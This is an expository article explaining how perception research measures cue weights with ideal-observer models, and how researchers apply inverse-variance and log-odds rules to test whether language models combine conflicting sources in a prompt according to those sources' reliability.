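# Measuring whether language models combine conflicting evidence like ideal observers

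## How perception research measures the weight of a cue

Cue combination means forming one judgement from several pieces of information about the same thing. Someone who picks up a mug can judge its height both by eye and by the gap between finger and thumb. Similarly, a language model may find two documents in its prompt that give different figures for the same quantity. In both cases, we can ask how much each piece of information should count and how much it does count. Perception researchers developed a method for answering both questions, mostly between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. They make two senses disagree slightly and measure how close the person's judgement is to what each sense indicates. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers applied the method to language models.

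In perception research, a cue is a piece of information about something unknown. The look of the mug is one cue to its height, and the feel of it is another. If a person judged the mug's height by eye a hundred times, forgetting each answer before giving the next, the answers would scatter around an average. Answers by touch would scatter too, probably more widely. The usual measure of scatter is the variance, σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. (Its square root, σ, is the standard deviation, which here is in millimetres.) The reliability of a cue is the inverse of its variance, 1/σ², so a cue with less scatter is more reliable. Reliability depends on the circumstances as well as on the sense. *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories*, by Bankieris, Bejjanki and Aslin, gives the example of finding a mug by sight and by the sound of a drink pouring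 into it. Sight normally locates things better than hearing, but in the dark a sensible person would rely on it less.

For a long time psychologists mostly asked which sense dominates when two conflict. In 1964 Rock and Victor had people grasp a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look like a rectangle, and vision almost entirely determined the shape they perceived. This is called visual capture. It doesn't happen with every property; vision and touch contribute about equally to how rough a surface seems. Ernst and Banks (2002) proposed that both cases follow from one principle, that people weight each sense in proportion to its reliability for the property they are judging, and that capture occurs when one sense is far more reliable than the other.

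To test a proposal like that, researchers need to know the right proportions. They get them from an ideal observer, a calculated reasoner that makes the best possible use of the information given, under stated assumptions. This is useful even if people aren't ideal. Landy, Banks and Knill, in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, point out that working out the ideal answer forces researchers to specify exactly the task and the available information. If people then depart from that answer, either they are combining the cues badly or the researchers have misdescribed the problem people are solving.

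### The inverse-variance rule

Let s be the true height of the mug, x₁ the estimate from vision and x₂ the estimate from touch. Suppose that both estimates are unbiased (right on average), that their errors are independent (an overestimate by eye makes an overestimate by touch no more likely), and that the errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average:

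ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The weights have to add up to one. Each estimate equals s on average, so ŝ averages (w₁ + w₂)s, and any other total would make the answer systematically too tall or too short. That leaves one free choice, w₁, and the best choice is the one that gives ŝ the least scatter. Because the errors are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

variance of ŝ = w₁²σ₁² + (1 − w₁)²σ₂²

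Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives w₁σ₁² = (1 − w₁)σ₂², and therefore

w₁ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Under this inverse-variance rule, each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability. The derivation so far has not assumed Gaussian errors, so it shows only that the rule gives the best weighted average, and some other kind of formula might do better. If the errors are Gaussian, no other unbiased formula does better. If, in addition, the person had no reason beforehand to expect one height over another (a flat prior), ŝ is also the most probable height given the two cues.

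So the first prediction concerns the weights. The second comes from putting those weights back into the formula for the variance:

variance of ŝ = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), or equivalently 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Reliabilities add. The combined estimate therefore has less error than the better cue has alone, even when the other cue is poor.

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 mm by eye and 4 mm by touch. The variances are 4 and 16, so vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The combined variance is 3.2, so the standard deviation is about 1.8 mm, only slightly better than the 2 mm from vision alone. The gain is largest when the cues are equally reliable. Two cues of 2 mm each give 1.4 mm, an improvement by a factor of √2, which is the most that two cues can give. An experimenter who wants to test the second prediction therefore has to make the cues about equally reliable, or the improvement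 will be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

A person who never blends the cues can still satisfy the first prediction. If they judge by sight on 80 per cent of trials and by touch on the other 20 per cent, their average answer over many trials will match the ideal observer's. But their answers will vary more. Even when the cues agree about the height, the variance is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4, which is twice the ideal observer's and higher than the variance from vision alone. Researchers therefore need to measure precision as well as average answers to distinguish integration (blending cues within one answer) from switching (following one cue on some trials and another on the rest).

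### Why the cues have to disagree

Researchers can't measure the weights of vision and touch with ordinary objects, because the two cues agree. If a mug looks 55 mm tall and feels 55 mm tall, the weighted average is 55 mm whatever the weights are, so a person who ignores touch gives the same average answer as one who ignores vision.

Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, describe the way round this, which they call perturbation analysis after a similar technique in engineering. The experimenter shifts one cue by a small known amount, leaves the other where it was, and measures how far the judgement moves. The weight of the shifted cue is the ratio of the two:

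weight = change in the judgement / change in the cue

If touch indicates that the bar is 52 mm tall, vision indicates 58 mm and the person judges it to be 56.8 mm, vision has a weight of 0.8. The judgement is 4.8 mm above the height indicated by touch, which is 0.8 of the 6 mm difference between the two cues.

It is hard to find out that the person's judgement is 56.8 mm, because people are not good at reading off millimetres from their own perception, and a step of one on a rating scale may not mean the same everywhere on the scale. So the experimenter asks for a comparison. The participant meets two objects, one whose cues conflict and one whose cues agree, and says which is taller. Over many trials, the experimenter varies the height of the consistent object and plots how often the participant calls it taller, which produces an S-shaped curve. The curve crosses 50 per cent at the point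 of subjective equality, where the consistent object seems as tall as the conflicting one, and the height at that point gives the weight. The steepness of the curve gives the scatter, since a person with precise estimates goes from "shorter" to "taller" over a narrow range. The same trials supply the data for both predictions.

In a simple early experiment, reported in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, Landy, Maloney and Young used images of a textured cylinder rocking back and forth, in which the motion and the texture could indicate different depths. They held the depth from motion at 6.6 cm and varied the depth from texture between 4.4 and 8.8 cm. The matching depths fell on a straight line whose slope, 0.62, was the weight of texture. Each extra centimetre of depth in the texture added 0.62 cm to the judged depth. When they made the texture less informative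 by randomly varying the shapes of its spots, its weight fell. As the conflict grew, the S-shaped curves moved sideways without becoming shallower. This counts against switching, because a person who goes by texture on some trials and motion on others should give more scattered answers as the conflict grows. All the results came from one participant, who was also an experimenter, so they are better evidence that the method works than that people in general behave this way.

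The conflict between the cues has to be small, because a large conflict can itself change the weights, and the experiment then no longer measures the effect of the cues' reliabilities. Suppose one cue indicates that a surface faces the viewer head-on and another indicates that it is slanted by 60 degrees. With equal weights, the rule gives 30 degrees, which is far from both. A better guess is that one cue rests on a false assumption and deserves little or no weight. For example, a texture that seems to recede may be a photograph of a receding texture. People do something like this. Landy and colleagues review experiments in which the perceived slant lies between the two cues when they are close and moves to one of them when they are far apart. They also describe a study in which people stopped combining sight and touch when the object they felt was in a different place from the one they saw.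 To check that the conflict is small enough, experimenters can use several sizes of conflict and see whether the weight stays the same.

### Vision and touch

Ernst and Banks ran the experiment that made the method famous. Four people aged 22 to 33, who did not know its purpose, judged the height of a virtual horizontal bar, which averaged 55 mm. They saw the bar in a mirror as a three-dimensional image made of random dots, and felt it through two force-feedback devices, one on the index finger and one on the thumb, which pushed back when the fingers reached the bar's simulated position. This setup let the experimenters set the seen height and the felt height independently. They made the visual cue less reliable by displacing the dots at random in depth, over a range equal to 0, 67, 133 or 200 per cent of the 3 cm step between the bar and its background, and left the touch cue unchanged.

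In the single-cue trials, participants either saw or felt two bars in succession and said which was taller. They did half of these trials before the ones that combined sight and touch, and half afterwards. Ernst and Banks defined the threshold as the height difference that a participant judged correctly 84 per cent of the time. This is √2 times the standard deviation of a single estimate, because each choice compares two noisy estimates. The threshold for touch was about 8.5 per cent of the bar's height, or 4.7 mm. For vision it rose from 4 per cent (2.2 mm) without noise to 20 per cent (11 mm) at the highest noise level.

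Putting the squares of these rounded thresholds into the formula gives vision a weight of about 0.82 when the image is clean and about 0.15 when it is noisiest. The prediction is demanding because it comes entirely from the single-cue trials and has no parameter that can be adjusted to fit the judgements people make with both cues.

On the conflict trials, participants compared two bars. The seen and felt heights of one bar agreed, while those of the other differed by 0, 3 or 6 mm in either direction, never more than 11 per cent of the height. Participants had one second with each bar and received no feedback. When the experimenters asked at the end, none of the four had noticed any conflict.

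The observed weights closely followed the predicted ones. With a clean image the judged height was near the seen height, much as in visual capture. As the noise increased it moved towards the felt height, and at the highest noise level it depended mostly on touch. The noise level varied randomly from trial to trial, so participants could not have fixed their weights for a whole block; the weights must have adjusted within the second that each bar was present. The second prediction also held, since thresholds with both cues were similar to those the rule predicts. At the extremes this is a weak test, because with a clean image the rule predicts a combined threshold of about 2.0 mm, against 2.2 mm for vision alone. The intermediate noise levels, where vision and touch were closer in reliability, provide stronger evidence.

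This weighting doesn't require the observer to calculate a variance. Ernst and Banks sketch how groups of nerve cells, each responding most to a particular height, could produce the same behaviour if the brain multiplied their responses together. A blurred visual input would spread the visual response over more cells, which would shift the peak of the product towards touch.

### Vision and hearing

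Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, did the same for the location of an event. In ventriloquism, a voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth, and the standard explanation had been that vision captures sound. Alais and Burr presented blurred blobs of light together with clicks, up to 10 degrees apart, and asked participants to imagine a ball hitting the screen. Participants located the click alone with a standard deviation of about 6 degrees. For the light alone, the standard deviation ranged from about 1 degree with the smallest blobs to about 20 with the largest.

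With small blobs, the light dominated, as in the theatre. With blobs 64 degrees wide, the sound dominated, and with blobs of intermediate width, the perceived position was near the average of the two. The rule predicted this reversal from the single-cue trials alone, whereas a fixed preference for vision cannot produce it.

Alais and Burr also examined precision more closely, choosing for each of six people a blob about as hard to locate as the click. With both cues, thresholds were lower than the average single-cue threshold by a factor of 1.425, close to the 1.414 that the rule predicts. All six people did better with both cues than with their better cue alone. Most of the individual gains were too small to rule out chance, but the group's gain was statistically significant.

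### Where people depart from the rule

Some experiments fit the rule less closely. Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin (2003), in *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization*, had ten people locate an event from a bump in a random-dot image and a burst of noise over headphones. On the conflict trials, the bump was 1.5 degrees to the left of centre and the sound 1.5 degrees to the right. Visual noise, set at five levels, scattered between 10 and 62 per cent of the dots. The average weight of vision was about 0.8 at the lowest noise level and fell steadily as noise increased, until vision and hearing had about equal weight. The rule predicts this direction of change, but at every noise level people relied on vision more than their own single-cue performance justified.

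These participants therefore responded to changes in reliability without giving each cue the right weight. Battaglia and colleagues could account for the gap by supposing that people treat vision as more reliable than it is, which they modelled as a prior favouring small visual variances. The model fits well, but they set the prior using the same data, and they say the proper test would be whether it predicts judgements in other situations.

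Alais and Burr suspect that the experiments' designs explain why their results differ from those of Battaglia and colleagues. Battaglia and colleagues always put the image on the left and the sound on the right, and the perceptual system can adapt to a constant offset by recalibrating one sense against the other. Alais and Burr varied the direction of the conflict. They also trained their participants extensively on the listening task, which may have taught them to rely more on hearing. They do not claim to know which difference mattered.

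The prediction itself may also be wrong. Some of the scatter in a person's answers may arise after the cues have been combined, for instance when the person makes a decision. Single-cue trials then overstate the variance of both cues by the same amount, which pulls the predicted weights towards one half. In the data of Battaglia and colleagues, this late noise could explain why the predicted weight for vision was too low when vision was the better cue. Where vision was the worse cue, late noise would make the prediction too high. Since the prediction was too low even at the highest noise level, late noise cannot fully explain the discrepancy.

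If an experimenter overlooks a cue that people are using, the measured weights of the other cues can be wrong and people can look less than ideal. Landy and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Buckley and Frisby, who varied the depth of a ridge as indicated by its texture and by binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images. On a computer screen both cues affected the judgement. With real ridges, made of textured card wrapped round wooden forms, people relied almost entirely on disparity, and each extra centimetre of depth from disparity added about 0.95 cm to the judgement. Disparity signals are unlikely to be that much better for real ridges than for a screen, so the likely explanation is focus. A screen is flat, so the focus of the eye indicates zero depth, which conflicts with disparity. On a real ridge focus and disparity agree, and an experimenter who overlooks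 focus credits disparity with the weight of both. When participants looked through pinholes, which make everything about equally sharp, the results for real ridges became like those for the screen.

Most studies with small conflicts between cues have found weights close to the ideal ones, whether the cues were all visual or came from different senses. Researchers still dispute whether such data prove that perception is optimal.

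### Counting wins and measuring weights

Most tests of how language models handle conflicting knowledge give a model two sources that contradict each other and count how often it follows each, without varying the strength of the evidence. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, sets passages of text against entries from a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "film, shot in, city". On questions that either source could answer alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer 87 per cent of the time when both sources were correct, 52 per cent when the text was false and 32 per cent when the database entries were false. This suggests that models can put too much trust in neatly structured data. It does not yield a weight, because the test does not set how much more reliable one source is than the other, so there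 is no ideal figure to compare with the 32 per cent. Even when the reliabilities are known, counting how often each source wins is a crude measure, because an ideal observer forced to choose between two sources always picks the more reliable one, whether it is slightly or vastly better. Perception researchers instead vary the reliability of a source in steps, set it in conflict with another by a known amount, and measure how far the answer moves. For a quantity such as a height or a temperature, the inverse-variance rule gives the ideal weights directly. For yes-or-no reports, the evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability for an answer to the probability against it.

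## The ideal answer when sources in a prompt disagree

Ernst and Banks used the scatter in people's judgements by sight alone and by touch alone to work out how much each sense should count. With a language model, the experimenter can also describe a source in words, for example as right 90 per cent of the time, as right in seven of its last eight reports, or as a professor. An answer is reliability-optimal if each report influences it exactly as much as its source's reliability justifies. An ideal observer would reach this answer from the same description using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

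The ideal answer can be calculated only if the prompt describes its sources precisely enough. A stated percentage nearly determines the answer, and so does a track record with one more assumption, but a job title is too vague. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) attributed the same hint on a multiple-choice question to a professor, a friend or a dog. The professor's hint should presumably shift the model's answer the most, but nobody can calculate by how much.

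### Yes-or-no reports

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability r, whichever answer is true. If the true answer is yes, the source says yes with probability r. If the true answer is no, it says yes only by mistake, with probability 1 − r. So a "yes" is r/(1 − r) times as likely when yes is true as when no is true, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

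odds of yes after the report = odds of yes before it × r/(1 − r)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(r/(1 − r))

A "yes" from a source adds the logarithm of the source's odds of being right to the log odds that the claim is true, and a "no" subtracts the same amount. If several sources err independently, their contributions add up. With natural logarithms, a source that is right half the time contributes nothing, a 60 per cent source 0.41, a 90 per cent source 2.20 and a 99 per cent source 4.60. Going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore adds slightly more weight than going from 50 to 90.

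Suppose a source that is right 90 per cent of the time says yes, one that is right 60 per cent of the time says no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The first report makes the odds 9 to 1 for yes. The second multiplies them by 4/6, which leaves 6 to 1, or a probability of 6/7 = 0.857. A model that answers 0.9 has ignored the weaker source. A model that averages the two sources' probabilities for yes, 0.9 and 0.4, gets 0.65, which gives the weaker source far too much weight. Averaging also fails when the sources agree. If both say yes, the odds are 13.5 to 1 and the probability is 0.93, higher than either source alone would give, while the average of 0.9 and 0.6 is only 0.75.

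If a source is more accurate when one answer is true than when the other is, the rule needs its accuracy in each case, not just an overall figure such as 90 per cent. A smoke alarm, for example, may catch nearly every fire but also go off whenever someone makes toast, so its silence is stronger evidence of no fire than its sound is of a fire.

The log-odds rule comes from the study of voting. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of five judges who decide independently, two of them right 90 per cent of the time and three right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than one of the better judges alone. Weighting each vote by log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the judge's accuracy, raises the figure to 92.7 per cent. With these weights, the two better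 judges decide the outcome when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Unlike a weight under the inverse-variance rule, a judge's log-odds weight depends only on that judge's own accuracy.

The same example shows why yes-or-no decisions reveal little about weights. The ideal weight of a good judge is about 5.4 times that of a weaker one, but a ratio of 3, or of more than 20, produces the same decisions. To tell these weightings apart, an experimenter needs the model's probabilities as well as its decisions.

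### More than two options

On a multiple-choice question with K options, a source can be wrong in K − 1 ways. The simplest assumption is that it spreads its errors evenly, so that each wrong option has a probability of (1 − r)/(K − 1). The source then recommends option B with probability r if B is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/(K − 1) if any other option is. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives the contribution of the report:

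log((K − 1)r/(1 − r))

The report raises or lowers the odds of B against every other option by the same factor, so the odds among the others don't change. With two options, the formula reduces to the one for yes-or-no reports. With more options, the same accuracy is stronger evidence, because a source that was guessing would be right less often. A source that is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5 with two options and by 4.5 with four.

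The contribution is zero when r = 1/K, which is chance, and negative below it. On a four-option question, a source that is right 10 per cent of the time should cut the odds of whatever it recommends to a third. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) use the rule to pool the answers of nine small language models in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, and note that such a source is "voted against rather than merely ignored". In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that no way of pooling the answers is more accurate than this rule if the models err independently, but for a later method they suggest leaving out any model that does worse than chance. Leaving a source out is convenient when accuracies are uncertain, but it wastes information when the prompt states the accuracy.

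Real errors are rarely spread evenly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general formula for a source's contribution as log(r/(1 − r)) − log ν, where ν is the probability that the source, when it errs, gives this particular wrong answer. Suppose a source that is right 60 per cent of the time recommends B, and four in five of its mistakes are B when the truth is A. Its recommendation then multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.6/(0.4 × 0.8), or about 1.9, instead of the 4.5 that evenly spread errors would give. An answer is weaker evidence when the source often gives it by mistake.

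Ai and colleagues avoid this problem by shuffling the option labels, which makes errors uniform over the letters A to D. This works for a program that sees only letters. A language model also reads the options and may recognise a tempting wrong one, so an experiment's prompt has to specify how the source errs. Guo and colleagues describe a predictor that picks evenly among the wrong options.

### Track records

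A source that was right in seven of its last eight reports need not have an accuracy of 87.5 per cent. It may have been lucky: a source with a true accuracy of 75 per cent gets at least seven out of eight about 37 per cent of the time. An ideal observer therefore considers every possible value of r and weights each by how well it explains the record. If all values between 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next report is right, after k right out of n, is

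∫ r · rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dr / ∫ rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dr = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result follows from a standard formula, which gives the integral of rᵃ(1 − r)ᵇ as a!b!/(a + b + 1)!. This is Laplace's rule of succession. It is as if the source had made two more reports, one right and one wrong.

A record of seven right out of eight then gives an estimated accuracy of 8/10, or 80 per cent. A report from this source multiplies the odds by 4, whereas a report from a source known to be 87.5 per cent accurate would multiply them by 7. A longer record narrows the gap. With 70 right out of 80, the estimate is 86.6 per cent and a report multiplies the odds by about 6.5. The correction matters most for perfect records. The rule gives 90 per cent for eight out of eight, whereas the raw proportion would make the source infallible, and no amount of contrary evidence could outweigh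 its report.

Someone who expects sources to be mostly right could reasonably replace the flat starting assumption with another. If they start as though they had already seen eight right reports and two wrong ones, a record of seven right out of eight brings their estimate to 15/18, or 83 per cent, so a model that acts on 83 per cent instead of 80 has not made a mistake. A safer test is to compare how much the model trusts sources that have the same percentage of right reports but records of different lengths. Anyone who began by expecting less than 87.5 per cent should trust a source that was right 70 times out of 80 more than one that was right seven times out of eight.

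Uncertainty about a source's accuracy also limits how much a second report from it can add. Suppose the source that was right seven times out of eight makes two separate observations and says yes both times. If its accuracy were known to be 80 per cent, the odds would be 16 to 1. They are only 12 to 1 because both reports depend on the same unknown accuracy. If the source is less accurate than its record suggests, both reports are weaker evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives exact ideal answers for such cases.

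A prompt can include a source's accuracy rate and still not determine the ideal answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) includes a set of prompts in which a source's reports on earlier forecasting tasks were judged accurate either 95 or 55 per cent of the time. The source now puts the probability of an outcome at, say, 0.75. The prompt omits the number of earlier tasks and the criterion for judging a forecast of 0.75 accurate. The 95 per cent source should count for more than the 55 per cent one, but there is not enough information to calculate a single correct probability.

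### Where the reliabilities come from

Researchers have taken the numbers for these formulas from the prompt, from the errors a model makes with each cue alone, or from the probabilities it gives with each cue alone. The same model can look ideal by one of these standards and badly wrong by another.

In the benchmark from *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), the prompt supplies both the prior and the reliability of the conflicting source. The model first receives several cues with stated reliabilities, and their log-odds add up to a known confidence p in one answer. Then a source of reliability r asserts the opposite. The odds of the opposite answer become (1 − p)/p × r/(1 − r), which is more than 1 exactly when r is greater than p. A source that is 75 per cent reliable should therefore overturn an answer held with 70 per cent confidence but not one held with 80 per cent. Guo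 and colleagues take only the source's reliability from the prompt. For the prior, they use the probabilities that the model gives without a hint, because the model already has some idea of the answers to real exam questions.

A reference of this kind can show that a model fails to use figures in its prompt, but not why. The model may make arithmetic errors, ignore a figure, or treat it as unreliable.

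Ernst and Banks's method carries over more directly. The experimenter gives the model many pictures without text and many texts without pictures, compares its estimates with the true values, and puts the two error variances into the inverse-variance rule. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) introduces BayesBench, a benchmark in this tradition that tests how models estimate magnitudes and combine noisy cues of different kinds. The prompt need not state how reliable each source is, so a bad score cannot be the result of the model discounting a stated figure. But this standard does not penalize a model for misreading a perfectly clear chart, as long as the model relies on charts correspondingly little. The model may also have no way to tell how badly it reads charts, and then the failure lies more in estimating its own reliability than in combining the evidence.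 Systematic errors are also a problem. If a model reads every picture 10 per cent too high, its errors vary little, so the rule gives pictures too much weight.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, start instead from the model's own probabilities. They ask for the colour of the sky, for example, and supply a passage that describes it as grey and a photograph in which it is blue. They measure the log-odds of grey against blue with the passage alone (s_T), with the photograph alone (s_V) and with neither (π₀). Each of the single-cue figures already includes the prior, so adding them counts it twice, and the ideal observer takes it away once:

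ideal log-odds with both cues = s_T + s_V − π₀

Suppose the odds that the sky is grey are 9 to 1 given only the passage, 1 to 4 given only the photograph, and 1 to 2 given neither, since skies are more often blue. The ideal odds given both are 9 × 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.82. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, use the same calculation as their reference, and replace the photograph with a blank grey image to measure the effect of the text alone.

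"Weight" has a different meaning here than under the inverse-variance rule, where the weights add up to one and shift with reliability. In these experiments the ideal weight of every cue is exactly 1, because a blurred photograph shown alone already moves the log-odds less than a clear one. A weight of 0.7 means that the photograph has only 70 per cent of its usual effect once text is present. Basavaraj and Chandel point out that this reference has the advantage of giving a model credit for correctly following clear text over an image it can't interpret.

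Barua and colleagues call an observer that adds its evidence in this way "calibrated", but they mean only that each cue has the same weight when combined with others as it has alone. The word usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right nine times out of ten when it is 90 per cent sure. A model that is very overconfident about everything it reads can still meet their definition.

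Suppose a source that is right 90 per cent of the time reports no, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time reports yes. Given either report alone, a model assigns the reported answer a probability of 0.95. Given both, it assigns each answer 0.5. The accuracies stated in the prompt imply a probability of 0.857 for no, so the model is clearly wrong by that standard. Judged against its own single-report probabilities, it is ideal, because two equal and opposite log-odds cancel. If the sources in the experiment really are right 90 and 60 per cent of the time, a model that follows whatever single report it sees will have those same accuracies, so it also fails a standard based on its own error rates. The model's mistake is to treat the two sources as equally reliable, and its single-report probabilities already contain that mistake.

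### Doubting the stated reliability

Someone has to tell the model that a source is right 90 per cent of the time, and the model may have reason to doubt it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, develop a theory of this for people. Their reasoner believes with probability τ that the description of a source is correct, and otherwise falls back on some alternative account of it. If the alternative is simply a source with a different accuracy r₀, the reasoner should behave as if the accuracy were

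τr + (1 − τ)r₀

If an observer is 80 per cent sure that a source is 90 per cent accurate, as described, and assumes that it is otherwise guessing, the observer should treat the source as 82 per cent accurate. This reduces the source's contribution to the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.52. A model that seems to underrate good sources may be discounting their stated accuracy in this way.

Doubt about the prompt can even justify moving towards a hint from a source described as always wrong. Suppose the questions have four options and the model gives that description a 70 per cent chance of being true. It gives the other 30 per cent to the source being right 90 per cent of the time, since people don't usually pass on hints from someone who is always wrong. The source's effective accuracy is then 27 per cent (0.3 × 0.9), just above the 25 per cent expected by chance, so the model should move slightly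 towards the hint.

This cannot justify every set of answers, and an experimenter can check its limits. For a given sender, τ and the alternative stay the same whatever accuracy is declared, so the effective accuracy must rise in a straight line with the declared one. Guo and colleagues used nine declared accuracies from 0 to 100 per cent, which is enough to check this.

Noor and Yang offer another test. For someone who fully trusts the description, only the ratio of the probabilities matters. A signal that occurs 90 per cent of the time if the answer is yes and 10 per cent if it is no should have the same effect as one that occurs 9 per cent and 1 per cent of the time. Someone who doubts the description reacts less to the rare signal, because seeing a signal that the description made unlikely under either answer is a reason to suspect the description. Their example is an email from a work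 acquaintance asking for money, which is so improbable that one suspects a scam. If a person puts 80 per cent trust in the description, and otherwise expects the signal half the time whatever the answer, the common signal multiplies the odds of yes by 4.6 and the rare one by only 1.6. Noor and Yang cite an experiment in which people's beliefs did change when a signal became rarer in this way.

It also matters who states a source's reliability. In Yang and Yeung's benchmark, the source states its own reliability along with its answer. Outside the benchmark, an ideal observer would trust such a claim less than a figure from a third party who had checked, because a liar would also claim to be 95 per cent accurate. Kawada and Kellis argue that anyone who can write into a prompt can claim any origin or authority there, and that nothing in the text itself can prove the claim.

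### Sources that may concern different things

Two reports can conflict because they describe different things. If one gives the temperature in Springfield as 12 degrees and another as 22, they may well refer to different Springfields, in which case the average, 17 degrees, is wrong for both.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, worked out the ideal answer for this situation. Their observer starts with a probability, p_common, that two cues have the same cause. It then compares how well each possibility explains the readings x₁ and x₂. A single cause makes a large difference between them unlikely, since both errors would have to be large. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a common cause:

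P(same) = p_common L_same / (p_common L_same + (1 − p_common) L_diff)

where L_same and L_diff are the probabilities of the two readings under a single cause and under separate causes. The final estimate is an average over both possibilities:

estimate = P(same) × combined estimate + (1 − P(same)) × estimate from the relevant cue alone

Suppose each of the two Springfield reports has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, temperatures vary between towns with a standard deviation of 10, and there is an even chance beforehand that both reports are about the same town. The table shows how an ideal observer should estimate the temperature in the first report's town when one reading is as far above the average as the other is below it. It leaves out a slight pull towards that average.

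| Difference between the reports | Probability of the same town | Weight of the second report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 74% | 0.37 |
| 4 degrees | 58% | 0.29 |
| 6 degrees | 29% | 0.15 |
| 10 degrees | 1% | under 0.01 |

The two reports are equally reliable throughout, so an observer who was sure that they concerned the same town would always give the second a weight of one half. The ideal observer is unsure, and the weight it gives the second report depends on the readings themselves, so no fixed pair of weights describes it. Körding and colleagues make the same point about perception experiments that measure only linear weights.

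To test whether people behave like this, they had 19 participants watch a brief visual pattern and listen to a burst of noise, each at one of five positions up to 10 degrees from the centre, and report where both had been. The pattern shifted the reported position of the sound towards it, and its relative influence shrank as the two moved apart. The model, with four parameters, accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the responses, compared with 56 per cent for a model that always combined the cues. Because the parameters were fitted to the same responses, this was a less demanding test than Ernst and Banks's, although the model still accounted for 96 per cent when it was fitted to half of the data and tested on the other half. The fitted value of p_common was only 0.28. Many later results show the same gradual change, with partial blending at intermediate distances, according to the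 review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*.

In a prompt, the experimenter can state that both sources describe the same town on the same day. Without that statement, p_common is unknown, so a weight of 0.3 for an equally good source may be an error or exactly right.

The ideal answer also depends on how errors are penalized. Körding and colleagues assume that the penalty grows with the square of the error, which makes a compromise between two possibilities the best estimate. For a date of birth, a near miss is as useless as any other wrong answer, so the ideal observer picks the more probable date instead of a date in between.

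### What the receiver already knows

The log-odds that a report contributes depend only on its source, but how much the report improves a reasoner's accuracy also depends on how accurate the reasoner already is. Suppose a reasoner answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p, is equally sure of every answer, and uses the log-odds rule to combine its answer with that of an independent source with accuracy r. When the two disagree, it goes with the more reliable one, so its accuracy becomes the larger of p and r. A 75 per cent source raises a 60 per cent reasoner to 75 per cent. It does not improve the accuracy of an 80 per cent reasoner, though agreement should still make that reasoner more confident and disagreement less so.

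An ideal observer never loses by listening, because it can discount whatever it hears. Actual models can lose, and Kawada and Kellis derive the point at which they do. Let G be a model's accuracy without help, P⁺ its accuracy after seeing a correct suggestion and P⁻ its accuracy after seeing a wrong one. If the source is right with probability r, the model's accuracy with the source is rP⁺ + (1 − r)P⁻. Setting this equal to G gives the reliability at which the source makes no difference:

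threshold = (G − P⁻)/(P⁺ − P⁻)

As long as the model is more accurate after correct suggestions than after wrong ones, a source raises its accuracy if the source's reliability is above the threshold and lowers it if below. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time unaided, 95 per cent with a correct suggestion and 30 per cent with a wrong one. The threshold is 0.4/0.65, or about 62 per cent, so a source that is right 60 per cent of the time lowers this model's accuracy. The formula assumes that the model treats suggestions the same way whatever their source's actual reliability.

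Kawada and Kellis estimated the threshold for nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on multi-step arithmetic. They had each model attempt every problem 48 times without help to measure its competence on that problem, and then showed it correct answers and near misses, which were wrong but close to the correct answer. Near misses raised accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 per cent on problems the models could hardly ever solve, presumably because they gave the models a rough idea of the answer. They cut accuracy to 40.8 per cent on problems the models always solved unaided.

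The threshold therefore rises steeply with competence. In every model it ranged at least from about zero to 95 per cent, so a source of almost any fixed reliability helped the model on some problems and harmed it on others. In five models it exceeded 100 per cent on some problems, so even correct suggestions lowered accuracy on them.

Kawada and Kellis take any threshold below 0 or above 100 per cent as proof that a model falls short of the ideal. They must be right about thresholds above 100 per cent, because every possible source then does harm, and an ideal observer would have ignored it. A threshold below zero is less convincing proof, because it means only that wrong suggestions help the model. They can also help an ideal observer who knows that the source's wrong answers are close to the right one.

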